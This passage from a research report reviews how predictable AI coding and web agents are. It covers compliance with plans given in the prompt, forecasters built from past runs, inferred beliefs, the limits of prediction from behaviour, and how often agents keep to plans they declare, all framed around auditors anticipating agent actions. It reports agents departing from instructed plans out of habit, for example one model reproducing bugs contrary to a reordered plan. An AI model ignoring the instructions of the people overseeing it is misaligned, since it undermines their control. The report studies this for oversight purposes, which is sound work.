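| Route | Coverage | Order | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| R N P | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
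| N P V | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| N R P | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| R N P V | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| N R P V | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that chose among these routes at random, without seeing the plan, would average 0.82. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the agent would have scored without the plan.

### Behaviour without a plan

In the no-plan setting, the prompt contained only the issue and an instruction to make the changes it required. Devstral-small still started by navigating and mostly followed N R P V, with some other activity in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the standard sequence, often skipping reproduction. The two DeepSeek models' runs were mostly just N P.

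These runs provide a base rate for judging compliance. When Devstral-small is given the plan and its actions match it, the match is weak evidence that it is following instructions, because it acts much the same without them. When a DeepSeek model given the plan reproduces the bug and validates the patch, the evidence is stronger, because DeepSeek models usually skip both phases when nobody asks for them.

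The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two rates. Suppose one model reproduces the bug in 95% of runs with the plan and 90% without it, while another does so in 45% and 5%. Among runs with the plan in which the model reproduces the bug, the plan accounts for at least 5 of every 95 for the first model, or about 5%, and at least 40 of every 45 for the second, or about 89%. The second model follows the plan much less often, but when it does reproduce the bug, the plan is very probably the reason.

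The DeepSeek models fit this second pattern loosely. With the standard plan in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 almost never went outside the four phases (fidelity 0.99), but it often omitted some or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance of the four models. Yet removing the plan reduced the number of issues solved much more for the DeepSeek models, especially R1, than for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. An instructed plan can evidently affect a run even when the agent follows it badly.

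A model's own no-plan runs are part of its behavioural history, so a task-only baseline for Devstral-small could use only the other three models' no-plan runs, and it would predict too little reproduction. Those runs must also use the same prompt, because the DeepSeek models behaved differently without the plan.

The baseline should also account for task difficulty. GPT-5 mini often went straight from navigation to patching on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. This may explain why its unsolved runs complied slightly more than its solved ones, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.285). Solved runs complied more for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), while DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference (p = 0.60). These are correlations, so they can't establish that following the plan solved the issue. The comparison between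 prompts is better evidence because the plan changes while the issues stay the same.

### Plans that conflict with habit

When a plan matches what an agent would do anyway, we can't tell from its compliance whether it is following the plan or acting from habit. Liu and colleagues also tested plans that conflict with some of the models' habits. The table gives average scores on solved runs for the two plans with a phase removed.

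| Model | No reproduction: coverage | Fidelity | Overall | No validation: coverage | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Devstral-small | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Devstral-small completed all three phases of the plan that omitted bug reproduction, but its fidelity was only 0.53. Fidelity for a three-phase plan is 0.60 when a run includes two other kinds of activity and 0.50 when it includes three, so a typical run included two or three kinds that the plan did not mention, one of which was reproduction. Still, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini both reproduced bugs less consistently under this plan than with no plan, so leaving a phase out of an otherwise complete plan seems to work as a mild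 instruction to skip it.

DeepSeek-V3's habit could explain almost all of its scores, even though they look like partial compliance. An agent that always did N P and ignored the plan would score 0.67 for coverage, 0.67 for order, 1 for fidelity and 0.76 overall. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.67, 0.67, 0.98 and 0.77, so someone who had seen only its no-plan runs could have forecast its overall score to within 0.01. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the plan, because a mixture of routes could produce the same averages.

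DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because they mostly show that the model's interaction with the scaffold is fragile. Under the plan without reproduction, it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, many of which ended early after repeated errors. Just adding a summary at the end led to malformed calls in 413 runs. On unsolved runs with validation removed, its coverage was 0.20 but its fidelity was a perfect 1.00, since a run that stops almost immediately has little opportunity to deviate from the plan.

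The clearest case of an agent overriding an instruction came with the reordered plan, N P R V, when Devstral-small continued to reproduce bugs before patching them. A run in the order N R P V scores 0.75 for order against this plan, and Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on solved runs and 0.71 on unsolved ones. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the new plan specified, but it already tended to do so without a plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents favour workflows that suit them over the prescribed order.

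The labels count any new test after the first edit as validation, so a run that obeyed this plan by patching first and then writing a reproduction test might appear as N P V and also score 0.75 for order. But Devstral-small's coverage was also high, at 0.93 even on unsolved runs, which means it was doing reproduction before the first edit, contrary to the plan.

Results from the plan that added existing tests provide some evidence in the other direction. The plan put those tests first, which is unusual, and GPT-5 mini consistently ran them first. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini normally started with navigation, so it seems to have responded to the instruction. Devstral-small also ran the tests, but only after navigating. Both models often ran existing tests under the standard plan too, which lowered their fidelity because that plan didn't list them. When the plan lists the tests, the same behaviour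 counts as compliance, so fidelity can rise without any change in what the agent does.

Repeating the plan during a run tests whether agents drift from it because it gets buried under file contents and error messages. Reminders of the standard plan every five steps raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other models, while all four models solved more issues. Devstral-small already covered nearly every phase, so its compliance had little room to rise. The gain for DeepSeek-V3 suggests that it skips phases partly because the plan loses influence as the run goes on. If so, a plan from early in a run may be a poorer guide to later steps than to early ones, even if nothing has made it obsolete.

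### Repeat runs and the limits of compliance scores

Because two runs with the same prompt can differ, some apparent effects of a plan could be noise. Liu and colleagues ran the standard setting three times and found statistically significant differences between the runs. For each model, they then kept only the issues it had solved in all three runs or failed in all three. This left 401 of the 497 issues for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. On these issues, the compliance scores were nearly identical to those on the full set.

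The check changed some results about success. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 issues with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one, but on the stable issues its success rate was 38% with the reordered plan and 38.3% with the standard one. The check is less informative about forecasting actions, because an agent can solve the same issue three times by three different routes. To judge how predictable the actions are, a researcher would need to know how often each phase recurs when the same agent repeats the same issue.

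The study also does not show whether declared plans predict behaviour. The plans it used came from the prompt and were the same for every run in a setting, so they could not help a forecaster tell one run from another.

A compliance score also does not measure forecast accuracy, because it contains no probabilities. Researchers could use the underlying trajectories to test forecasting by predicting each phase on held-out issues, with and without knowing which plan was in the prompt, and grading the predictions with a proper scoring rule. This test would show how much knowing the plan improves a forecast, but only for broad phases in a single scaffold, with models from 2024 and 2025.

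### Contamination as an explanation

Liu and colleagues suspect that training partly explains why agents follow the standard route unprompted. A model may have learned the usual workflow for these benchmarks, or it may have seen solutions to the test issues themselves (data contamination). In either case, an agent could match the plan without using it.

Some of the researchers' evidence of contamination comes from issues that agents solved only when they had no plan. There were 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1, but a check for randomness reduced these counts to 4, 16, 4 and 7. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent with the standard plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and got stuck trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Memory of the solution would explain this, but so would an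 easy fix combined with a misleading test. The researchers also take Devstral-small's ability to write correct patches without validating them as a sign of contamination, but this is ambiguous in the same way.

Other sources support the general concern. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Scale Labs, the public part of SWE-bench Pro uses code under strong copyleft licences, such as the GPL, to reduce the risk that models have trained on it.

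When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments on SWE-bench Pro, compliance with the plans was 13% lower on average. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and tended to check their patches with existing tests. They spent much of their effort on repeated navigation and patching, and many runs never reached validation. Most agents still skipped reproduction, so they complied relatively well with the plan that left it out.

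The drop could mean that familiarity with the older benchmark had inflated compliance, but SWE-bench Pro is also much harder. Scale Labs reports that when it introduced the benchmark, top models solved around 23% of its public set, compared with over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Harder issues could make agents abandon the usual route even if they had never seen either benchmark. The four models also solved so few of the 266 Python issues that the researchers kept only 31, each of which at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This removed the hardest issues, but it left a small sample and did not match the two benchmarks for difficulty. Separating the two explanations would require new issues as easy as the old ones.

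Either explanation is a reason to build the baseline from tasks like those the agent will face. Other agents' runs may agree more on a familiar, fairly easy benchmark than on new work. The task-only forecast would then look more accurate than it is in practice, leaving less room for a plan to improve on it.

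## Forecasting from past behaviour

A history baseline predicts an agent's actions from both the task and the agent's past behaviour. The simplest version counts how often each action follows another. More complex forecasters can look up similar moments in earlier runs, learn from their own wrong guesses, or train on the whole record. They can also try to infer what the agent believes and predict its choices from that.

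### Transition tables

Suppose a coding agent can only read a file, edit a file or run a test, and its logs contain 100 pairs of consecutive actions.

| Last action | Next: read | Next: edit | Next: test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 24 | 14 | 2 | 40 |
| Edit | 3 | 6 | 21 | 30 |
| Test | 6 | 18 | 6 | 30 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each next action. After an edit, for example, the agent runs a test with probability 21/30, or 70%. Always guessing "edit", the most common next action overall, would be right 38% of the time. Guessing the action that most often follows the last one is right 24 + 21 + 18 = 63% of the time. Knowing the last action reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 1.58 bits to 1.23.

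The same table also gives forecasts for later steps, but these quickly become less informative. Two steps after an edit, the chance of another edit is 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6, or about 50%, and the chance of a test falls to 29%. After several more steps, the forecast settles at roughly 27% read, 38% edit and 35% test, whatever the agent did last.

A transition table also leaves out what the agent saw. Suppose 18 of the 30 tests failed, and the agent edited the code after every failure and never after a pass. The table would give a 60% chance of an edit after any test, while a forecaster that also used the test results would have predicted correctly each time whether an edit came next.

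Including more of the recent past helps, but leaves fewer examples of each combination of actions. A table with a row for each pair of recent actions needs 9 rows here and 900 for an agent with 30 tools. With three recent actions, the 30-tool agent needs 27,000 rows, most of which would have two examples or fewer. *AutoTool* (2025) matches the agent's recent sequence of tools against a graph of past sequences, and makes no prediction if nothing matches. *TRACER* (2026) uses every tool call in the current turn and compares the whole conversation so far with the situations in which each past transition occurred.

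Neither system is a clean baseline for forecasting an agent's actions from its history. *AutoTool* adds a score for how closely each tool's description matches the agent's current thought, so its prediction draws on a plan if that thought states the next step. *TRACER* uses successful runs to identify the tool the agent should call next, which is not the tool it will call if it is about to make a mistake.

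### Three memories of earlier runs

Engineers want to predict an agent's next step because agents spend much of a run waiting, first for the model to choose an action and then for a page to load or a tool to respond. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, faster model to guess the next step and start the work early. If the guess is right, the result is ready sooner; otherwise, the software discards the work and the agent carries on as normal. The software only starts actions that read information, because it could not undo an action such as cancelling an order.

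Their forecaster without memory sees the current conversation but nothing from earlier tasks. They then give it three kinds of memory, which it updates after each completed task:

- A transition table like the one above, with separate counts for successful and failed runs and the names of the arguments that usually go with each action.
- An episodic memory, which stores segments of past runs with their full arguments. The forecaster converts a summary of the current situation into a list of numbers (an embedding) and retrieves the stored segments whose embeddings are most similar.
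- A confusion tracker, which counts the forecaster's mistakes. Once it has predicted one type of action three times when the agent took a particular other type, its prompt tells it to stop making that prediction.

The episodic memory can also store the forecaster's mistakes, such as predicting a click on element 7 when the agent clicked on element 12.

Two of these devices are better for saving time than for forecasting. The prompt built from the transition table lists moves with a high failure rate as ones to avoid. In the paper's sample prompt, one such move followed an order lookup 12% of the time, and a forecaster that followed this advice would never predict it. The confusion tracker's ban amounts to a forecast of 0%, which a logarithmic score would penalize heavily if the agent then took the banned action. Neither problem matters much to an engineer who needs only the single best guess.

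Li and colleagues tested the memories on six benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on shopping, forum and content-management websites, and VisualWebArena has 910 web tasks that also involve images. τ²-bench has 164 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In HotpotQA, an agent searches Wikipedia to answer 300 questions that each need several facts. The other two are ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and PDDL, a set of planning puzzles.

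The researchers recorded each agent's runs once and replayed them for every version of the forecaster, so differences in accuracy come from the forecaster alone. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini for the two web benchmarks and on GPT-5.4 for the others, and the main forecaster was GPT-4.1-mini. A prediction counted as correct only if the action and every argument matched. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the four benchmarks where the forecaster predicted the agent's next action.

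| Memory given to the forecaster | WebArena | VisualWebArena | τ²-bench | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 20.5 |
| Confusion tracker | 21.4 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 21.4 |
| Tracker and table | 21.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 21.1 |
| Tracker and episodes | 23.4 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Tracker, table and episodes | 23.5 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 27.0 |
| Tracker, episodes and wrong guesses | 23.7 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 26.0 |
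| Everything | 23.5 | 16.2 | 19.9 | 27.5 |

The best version beat the forecaster without memory by 3.9 points on WebArena, 4.9 on VisualWebArena, 7.2 on τ²-bench and 7.0 on HotpotQA. Episodes helped more than the transition table on all four benchmarks, probably because a retrieved episode includes argument values, while the table has only argument names. On VisualWebArena, adding the table to the episodes made the forecasts slightly worse.

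The τ²-bench gain is probably slightly overstated. With the tasks in two other orders, the full memory scored 17.6% and 17.4% instead of 19.9%, so the average gain over the three orderings was about 6 points. The choice of forecaster mattered at least as much. With GPT-5.4-nano, the best τ²-bench score was 30.3%, of which memory contributed 6.4 points, so that model was more accurate without any memory than GPT-4.1-mini was with the full memory.

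The paper's largest gains, from 16.3% to 40.0% on ALFWorld and from 17.6% to 33.8% on PDDL, were in predicting observations, meaning what the environment would return after the agent acted, rather than the agent's actions. A household simulator that describes the same shelf in the same words is easy to learn from experience, but its regularity is not evidence that the agent's choices are equally regular.

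### What a 20% hit rate means

Forecasts can save time even with a low hit rate. The researchers put the break-even point at about 5%, because a call to the small model costs little. On WebArena, a correct guess saves about 12 seconds, so memory saves roughly 48 extra seconds per 100 steps. However, a reviewer who relied on the same forecasts would be wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

The figures still understate how predictable the agents are. On the web benchmarks, most of the read-only actions are clicks, and the agent identifies what it clicks by an index number that the software assigns when it reads the page. These numbers differ between pages and can change each time a page loads, and the forecaster has not seen the page where the click will happen. A forecaster that correctly predicts the agent will open the order history can still score zero because it named element 7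 instead of element 12. Forecasts based on a written plan would have the same problem, since a plan to "open the order history" rarely includes an index number.

The timing of the forecast also lowers the scores. On τ²-bench and HotpotQA, the forecaster makes its prediction before the environment has responded, so it has to guess both the response and the action that follows. If a customer might reply with either a name or an order number, even perfect knowledge of the agent wouldn't be enough to predict the next lookup with certainty.

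Exact-match accuracy on the top guess also can't be converted into bits. A forecaster that spreads its probability sensibly over five plausible pages may have learned a lot about the agent and still name the right page only a fifth of the time. The replayed runs don't give a noise ceiling either, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 76% on WebArena was predictable.

Predictions were more accurate in runs where the agent succeeded. On WebArena, the best memory setting predicted 28.3% of actions in successful runs and 21.0% in failed ones, and on HotpotQA the figures were 34.6% and 18.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent searches more erratically in failed runs. History is therefore least reliable in the runs that most need an auditor's attention. Memory still helped in failed runs on τ²-bench, where it raised accuracy from 7.8% to 17.0%, a bigger gain than in successful ones.

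It is also unclear how much the memories capture the agent's habits, because each benchmark had only one agent and its memories recorded those habits together with the demands of the task. For example, almost any competent agent would look up a customer and then retrieve their order. A researcher could separate habits from task demands by filling the same memories with other agents' runs and measuring how much accuracy falls. On the two web benchmarks, the advantage from memory stayed at 3 to 5 points and grew little as runs accumulated. One possible explanation is that the forecaster quickly learned how the websites work and then learned little more about the agent.

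### Training a forecaster on the record

A forecaster can also be trained on past runs. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents, again to save waiting time. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 51,160 actions from 177 runs and tested it on 4,311 actions from 10 other runs. Its top prediction matched the agent's next action 46% of the time, up from 29% before fine-tuning. The correct action was among its top two predictions 61% of the time, up from 44%.

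These scores are much higher than those on the web benchmarks, even though a match here also requires the correct arguments. The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that coding agents are more predictable. The scores are probably higher partly because file names and test commands stay the same throughout a run, unlike index numbers on a web page.

The researchers assigned whole runs to training or testing, but the benchmark has only about 20 tasks, so the forecaster had almost certainly trained on other runs of the same tasks. The 46% therefore applies to an agent doing familiar tasks.

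The forecaster was trained on runs from Claude and Codex agents, but the agent in the main speed tests ran on a Qwen model, so the forecaster was closer to this report's task-only baseline than to its history baseline. Still, when the software ran the forecaster's guesses ahead of the Qwen agent, 42% of them were usable. For a second agent, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Yu and colleagues retrained the forecaster on that model's own runs, and 48% of its guesses were usable. The 6-point difference could come from training on the agent's own behaviour, but DeepSeek V4 Pro may also be easier to predict. Deciding between these explanations would require testing both forecasters on both agents.

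### Inferring what an agent believes

The forecasters described so far look for repeated patterns of action. Another approach is to infer a hidden cause of the agent's choices, such as how likely it thinks some event is, and predict new choices from that. This could work even when the record contains no similar choice.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine models, using 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average. For every case, they asked the model 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely the event was, and the other 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

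The model faced twelve of the decisions in three framings with matching stakes. The first was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second was a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not. The third treated a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. Someone who maximises the expected result should switch from no to yes at a probability of 20% in all three.

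The researchers assume that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. In the version that applies to all framings, the chance that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

where logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and τ is the probability at which the instructions call for a yes. β measures how sharply the model's answer depends on its belief, and α is a general lean towards yes or no. With α = 0, β = 2 and τ = 20%, a model with a belief of 10% says yes 16% of the time, and one with a belief of 40% says yes 88% of the time.

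To forecast a new case, the researchers estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the probability answers and the decisions predicted each other well. The forecasts ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing a second hidden number, or a more flexible link between belief and choice, hardly improved the forecasts.

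The researchers also ran a harder test, forecasting kinds of decision that the forecaster had never seen. They fitted the method on two framings and predicted the third, did the same with domains, and then changed both at once. The forecasts remained accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variance, but accuracy fell sharply for weaker ones. Some weaker models also responded to the framing itself, so a forecaster that had seen only one framing would get the others wrong. For example, some accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for the equivalent medical decision.

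For the best models, one direct question about the probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is encouraging for forecasting from what a model states. However, the models stated probabilities rather than plans, and the tests covered single decisions with no tools and no chance to change course.

The study also had no task-only baseline. Most models would presumably rate an elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure as more likely to have kidney disease, so one model's answers might predict another's quite well. The accuracy figures alone do not show how much of the inferred belief is specific to the model.

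In an experiment that comes closer to answering this, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, then asked further questions after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's stated probability for a case depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. The model and the case were the same in both comparisons, so the reasoning must have added something that varied from run to run. A forecaster might find that information in a written plan but could not have got it from earlier runs.

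### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict its next choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when this happens for an idealised agent that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff according to its internal model of the world. The observer knows what payoff the agent pursues and has seen enough to know the results of every option in the setting where the agent was observed. The agent is "grounded", meaning its own beliefs about those results are correct. These assumptions make prediction easier than it is in practice, since real agents make mistakes and may pursue something other than what the observer supposes.

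Then one part of the world changes, and the agent knows it. The agent is weakly predictable if at least one option would be a mistake under every internal model that fits the record, so the observer can rule that option out. It is strongly predictable if the same single option is best under every such model. When there are only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on a blood-pressure indicator *Z*, which is 1 for 40% of patients. Overall, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the system chooses treatment 1. Doctors then want to use the system for patients taking a second drug that sets *Z* to 1. Two internal models give the same results for everything the observer has seen but different results for these patients.

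| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting, both models | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| *Z* set to 1, first model | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| *Z* set to 1, second model | 80% | 40% | 0 |

In the record, all of the 40% of patients whose *Z* was already 1 recover with treatment 1, and half of them recover with treatment 0. The record doesn't include how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their *Z*. Anywhere from none to all of them might recover, so the overall recovery rate could be anything from 40% to 100% under treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% under treatment 0. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

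The paper's first theorem makes this exact. If the system sees no other information about the patient and the payoff is either 0 or 1, the observer can rule out option *d*\* exactly when some other option *d* satisfies

P(*Z* = 1, success | *d*) > P(*Z* = 1, success | *d*\*) + P(*Z* = 0 | *d*\*)

The left side is the worst case for *d*, in which everyone whose *Z* changes does badly. The right side is the best case for *d*\*, in which they all do well. In the example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if 40% exceeded 20% + 60%, which it does not. If *Z* had already been 1 for 90% of patients, and patients in that group who recovered had made up 70% of all patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0, the condition would be 70% > 20% + 10%. This holds, so the observer could be sure of treatment 1. History is therefore a good guide to a new setting if the agent has often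 met similar conditions before. Another theorem shows that an observer who knows that something has changed but has no idea how can never rule out any option.

These results concern certainty, which forecasters rarely need. The theorem covers every internal model that fits the record, however far-fetched, without assigning probabilities to them. An observer who thought the first model nine times as likely as the second could forecast treatment 1 with 90% confidence. The theorem is also compatible with the success of inferred beliefs across framings and domains, because a forecaster can do well on average without being able to rule anything out, and those experiments varied the questions while keeping the way the world worked the same.

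A plan could help most in this situation. If the system writes that the second drug makes treatment 0 the better choice, the observer learns something that no amount of past behaviour could have shown. An observer who thought the two models equally likely could gain up to one bit of information. The same sentence would add nothing in a familiar setting, where the history already predicts treatment 1.

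But Bellot and colleagues prove a limit on predicting from behaviour, and their proof does not connect what the system writes to its internal model. Both versions of the system might write the same plan, such as "choose the treatment with the best expected outcome", and then choose differently. A more specific plan helps only if the agent follows it. The usual evidence that it will is that it followed earlier plans, which is also behavioural history from the familiar setting. An agent could have carried out every plan it wrote there and still depart from one when conditions change.

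## Forecasting from a plan

How well a plan predicts an agent's actions depends on how the agent uses it, so search plans and written plans need to be considered separately.

### Plans from search

Chung and colleagues got the 40% and 87% figures for MuZero using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A level can have several solutions, so agents can solve it in different ways.

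One study compared four agents. MuZero and Thinker both plan with a learned model of the game, but MuZero follows a fixed search procedure while Thinker learns how to use the model. DRC has no such model, but it plays better with more computation per move, which suggests some internal planning. IMPALA has no model and shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained one network to predict the next five moves from the current position and move, and another that also received the agent's internal computation. This was the search plan for MuZero, every simulated sequence for Thinker, and activations inside the network for DRC and IMPALA.

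A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. If errors on different moves were independent, the 40% accuracy for MuZero without the plan would mean about 83% accuracy per move, and the 87% with the plan would mean about 97%. By this estimate, the plan removed roughly five in six errors on individual moves. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount.

The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the forecasts only moderately. They might have helped because they contain a plan, or because they describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from. The gain from IMPALA's activations supports the second explanation, because IMPALA isn't supposed to have a plan. The 2025 study of DRC described earlier found a plan inside that network, but the plan predicted the next moves poorly. A written plan could help a forecaster in the same way as IMPALA's activations. If it opens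 with a clear summary of the bug, the summary may improve the forecast even if the agent ignores every step that follows.

The researchers also painted one empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans helped with this forecast for MuZero and Thinker, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because those agents had learned to ignore the colour. The researchers had trained the world models to reproduce every feature of the picture, so the simulated sequences also showed the blue square. A coding agent's plan may omit relevant details. If the plan is to clear the build folder and the only copy of a log file is there, a reader can forecast that the folder will be cleared but not that the log will be lost.

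### Simulating the agent

Chung and colleagues also tried running DRC and IMPALA for five steps inside a learned copy of the game and giving the result to the predictor. These forecasts were more accurate than those from MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The copy was nearly perfect and the agents always took their most probable move, so the simulated run was almost the same as the real one. But the researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, so the experiment does not show that simulating an agent gives better forecasts than reading that same agent's plan.

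They then made the game harder to copy by using a much smaller world model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displaying the player's character up to one square from its true position. Forecasts of the agent's moves generally lost less accuracy when based on plans than when based on simulation. For the blue square, neither method was consistently better. Search can work with a rough world model as long as it estimates rewards and values well. A simulated agent has to react to the copy's picture of the game, and if that picture is garbled, the agent may behave in ways it never would in the real game. Each test used only one trained agent of each type, so the exact differences are uncertain.

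Reading a language-model agent's written plan takes far less work than simulating the agent, which would mean running it in advance in a copy of its working environment. Making such a copy is feasible for a code repository but much harder for a live website or a conversation with a customer. Because the agent samples its output, one simulated run would also show only one of the many ways it might act.

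### Turning written steps into a forecast

MuZero's plan is already a list of moves, but a forecaster has to translate a plan like "Work out why the date test fails, then fix it" into actions. The usual approach is to split the text into steps and drop any that no action could confirm, such as "think carefully about edge cases". Each remaining step needs a rule for which actions count as doing it. "Run the tests" might cover a standard test command, a build command that includes the tests, and a script the agent wrote itself. If the rules are too narrow, agents will seem to ignore their plans, and if they are too broad, almost any run will seem to follow its plan.

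Plans also leave out steps. An agent that plans to edit the parser and run the tests may read two files in between. Matching procedures therefore usually look for the planned steps in order and ignore any steps in between. This makes chance matches more likely, especially in long runs. Suppose the plan is to read, edit and test, and an agent picks one of those three actions at random at every step. The planned sequence would appear in 4% of three-step runs, 70% of ten-step runs and 98% of twenty-step runs. With 30 equally likely actions, it would appear in only about 3% of twenty-step runs, so a match is much stronger evidence when the planned actions are specific.

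A match over the whole run can also be measured only after the run ends. To forecast the next action, the forecaster must track which planned step is due and learn what the agent usually does at that point. Suppose the next unfinished step is to run the tests, and in 200 such moments in the training runs, the agent ran a test 110 times, read a file 50 times and made another edit 40 times. The forecast is 55% test, 25% read and 20% edit. If the forecast without the plan was 30%, 40% and 30%, the plan adds about 0.19 bits of information on average at such moments, even though the agent does something else first 45% of the time.

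When an agent revises its plan during a run, the safest method is to record when it wrote each version and use that version to forecast only later actions. The agent may have rewritten the final version to fit what it had already done, and if a researcher uses only the first version, a sensible response to new information looks like a broken plan. The forecast should also cover a fixed number of steps, because an agent that rewrites its plan before every action can match it perfectly without revealing anything about what it will do ten steps later.

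Oota and colleagues report that on ALFWorld, the simulated household, agents that had to keep to a fixed plan completed every step in 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. Agents that could revise the remaining steps after each observation completed every step in all tasks. Their plans were shorter, at about four steps instead of six, and revision also lets an agent drop any step it no longer needs. Both completion rates come from executors that impose the plan, so they don't show what an agent would do if it could ignore the plan.

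### How often agents keep to declared plans

In their main test, Oota and colleagues gave agents that freedom by putting the plan in the context of an ordinary step-by-step loop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B worked on 134 ALFWorld tasks, 500 coding issues from SWE-bench Verified, 204 WebArena tasks and 1,341 tasks from Mind2Web, another collection of website tasks. The researchers ran everything three times, with a limit of 24 environment actions per run.

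A rule-based program then matched plans to actions by intent and target. It allowed extra actions, but counted a plan as kept only if every step it could score appeared in the planned order. In one example, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The mug was on a second countertop, so the agent took seven actions instead of six, but every planned step appeared in order. An agent that had written no plan would probably have followed much the same steps, because the task requires finding the mug and cleaning it before putting it in the coffee machine.

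Another example shows a weakness of strict matching. The plan listed two routes, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. The plan was useful to a forecaster because it named both places in the order the agent tried them. But an agent that finds the tomato by one route has no reason to follow the other, so a fair score would use only the branch that applied. Oota and colleagues warn that plans of this kind are not directly comparable to ordered lists.

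The table gives the percentage of plans that agents followed in full, overall and for two ranges of plan length. We calculated the last column from the published figures. It shows the percentage expected for plans of 6–7 steps if agents carried out each step as reliably as in plans of 4–5 steps. The calculation treats steps as independent and uses 4.5 and 6.5 as the typical lengths.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Average steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 6–7 steps, expected |
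|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 6.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 24 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 6.1 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 23 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 7.6 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 36 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 26 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 19 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 13 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 4.6 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 14 |
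| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 11 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 58 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 6.7 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 47 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 55 |
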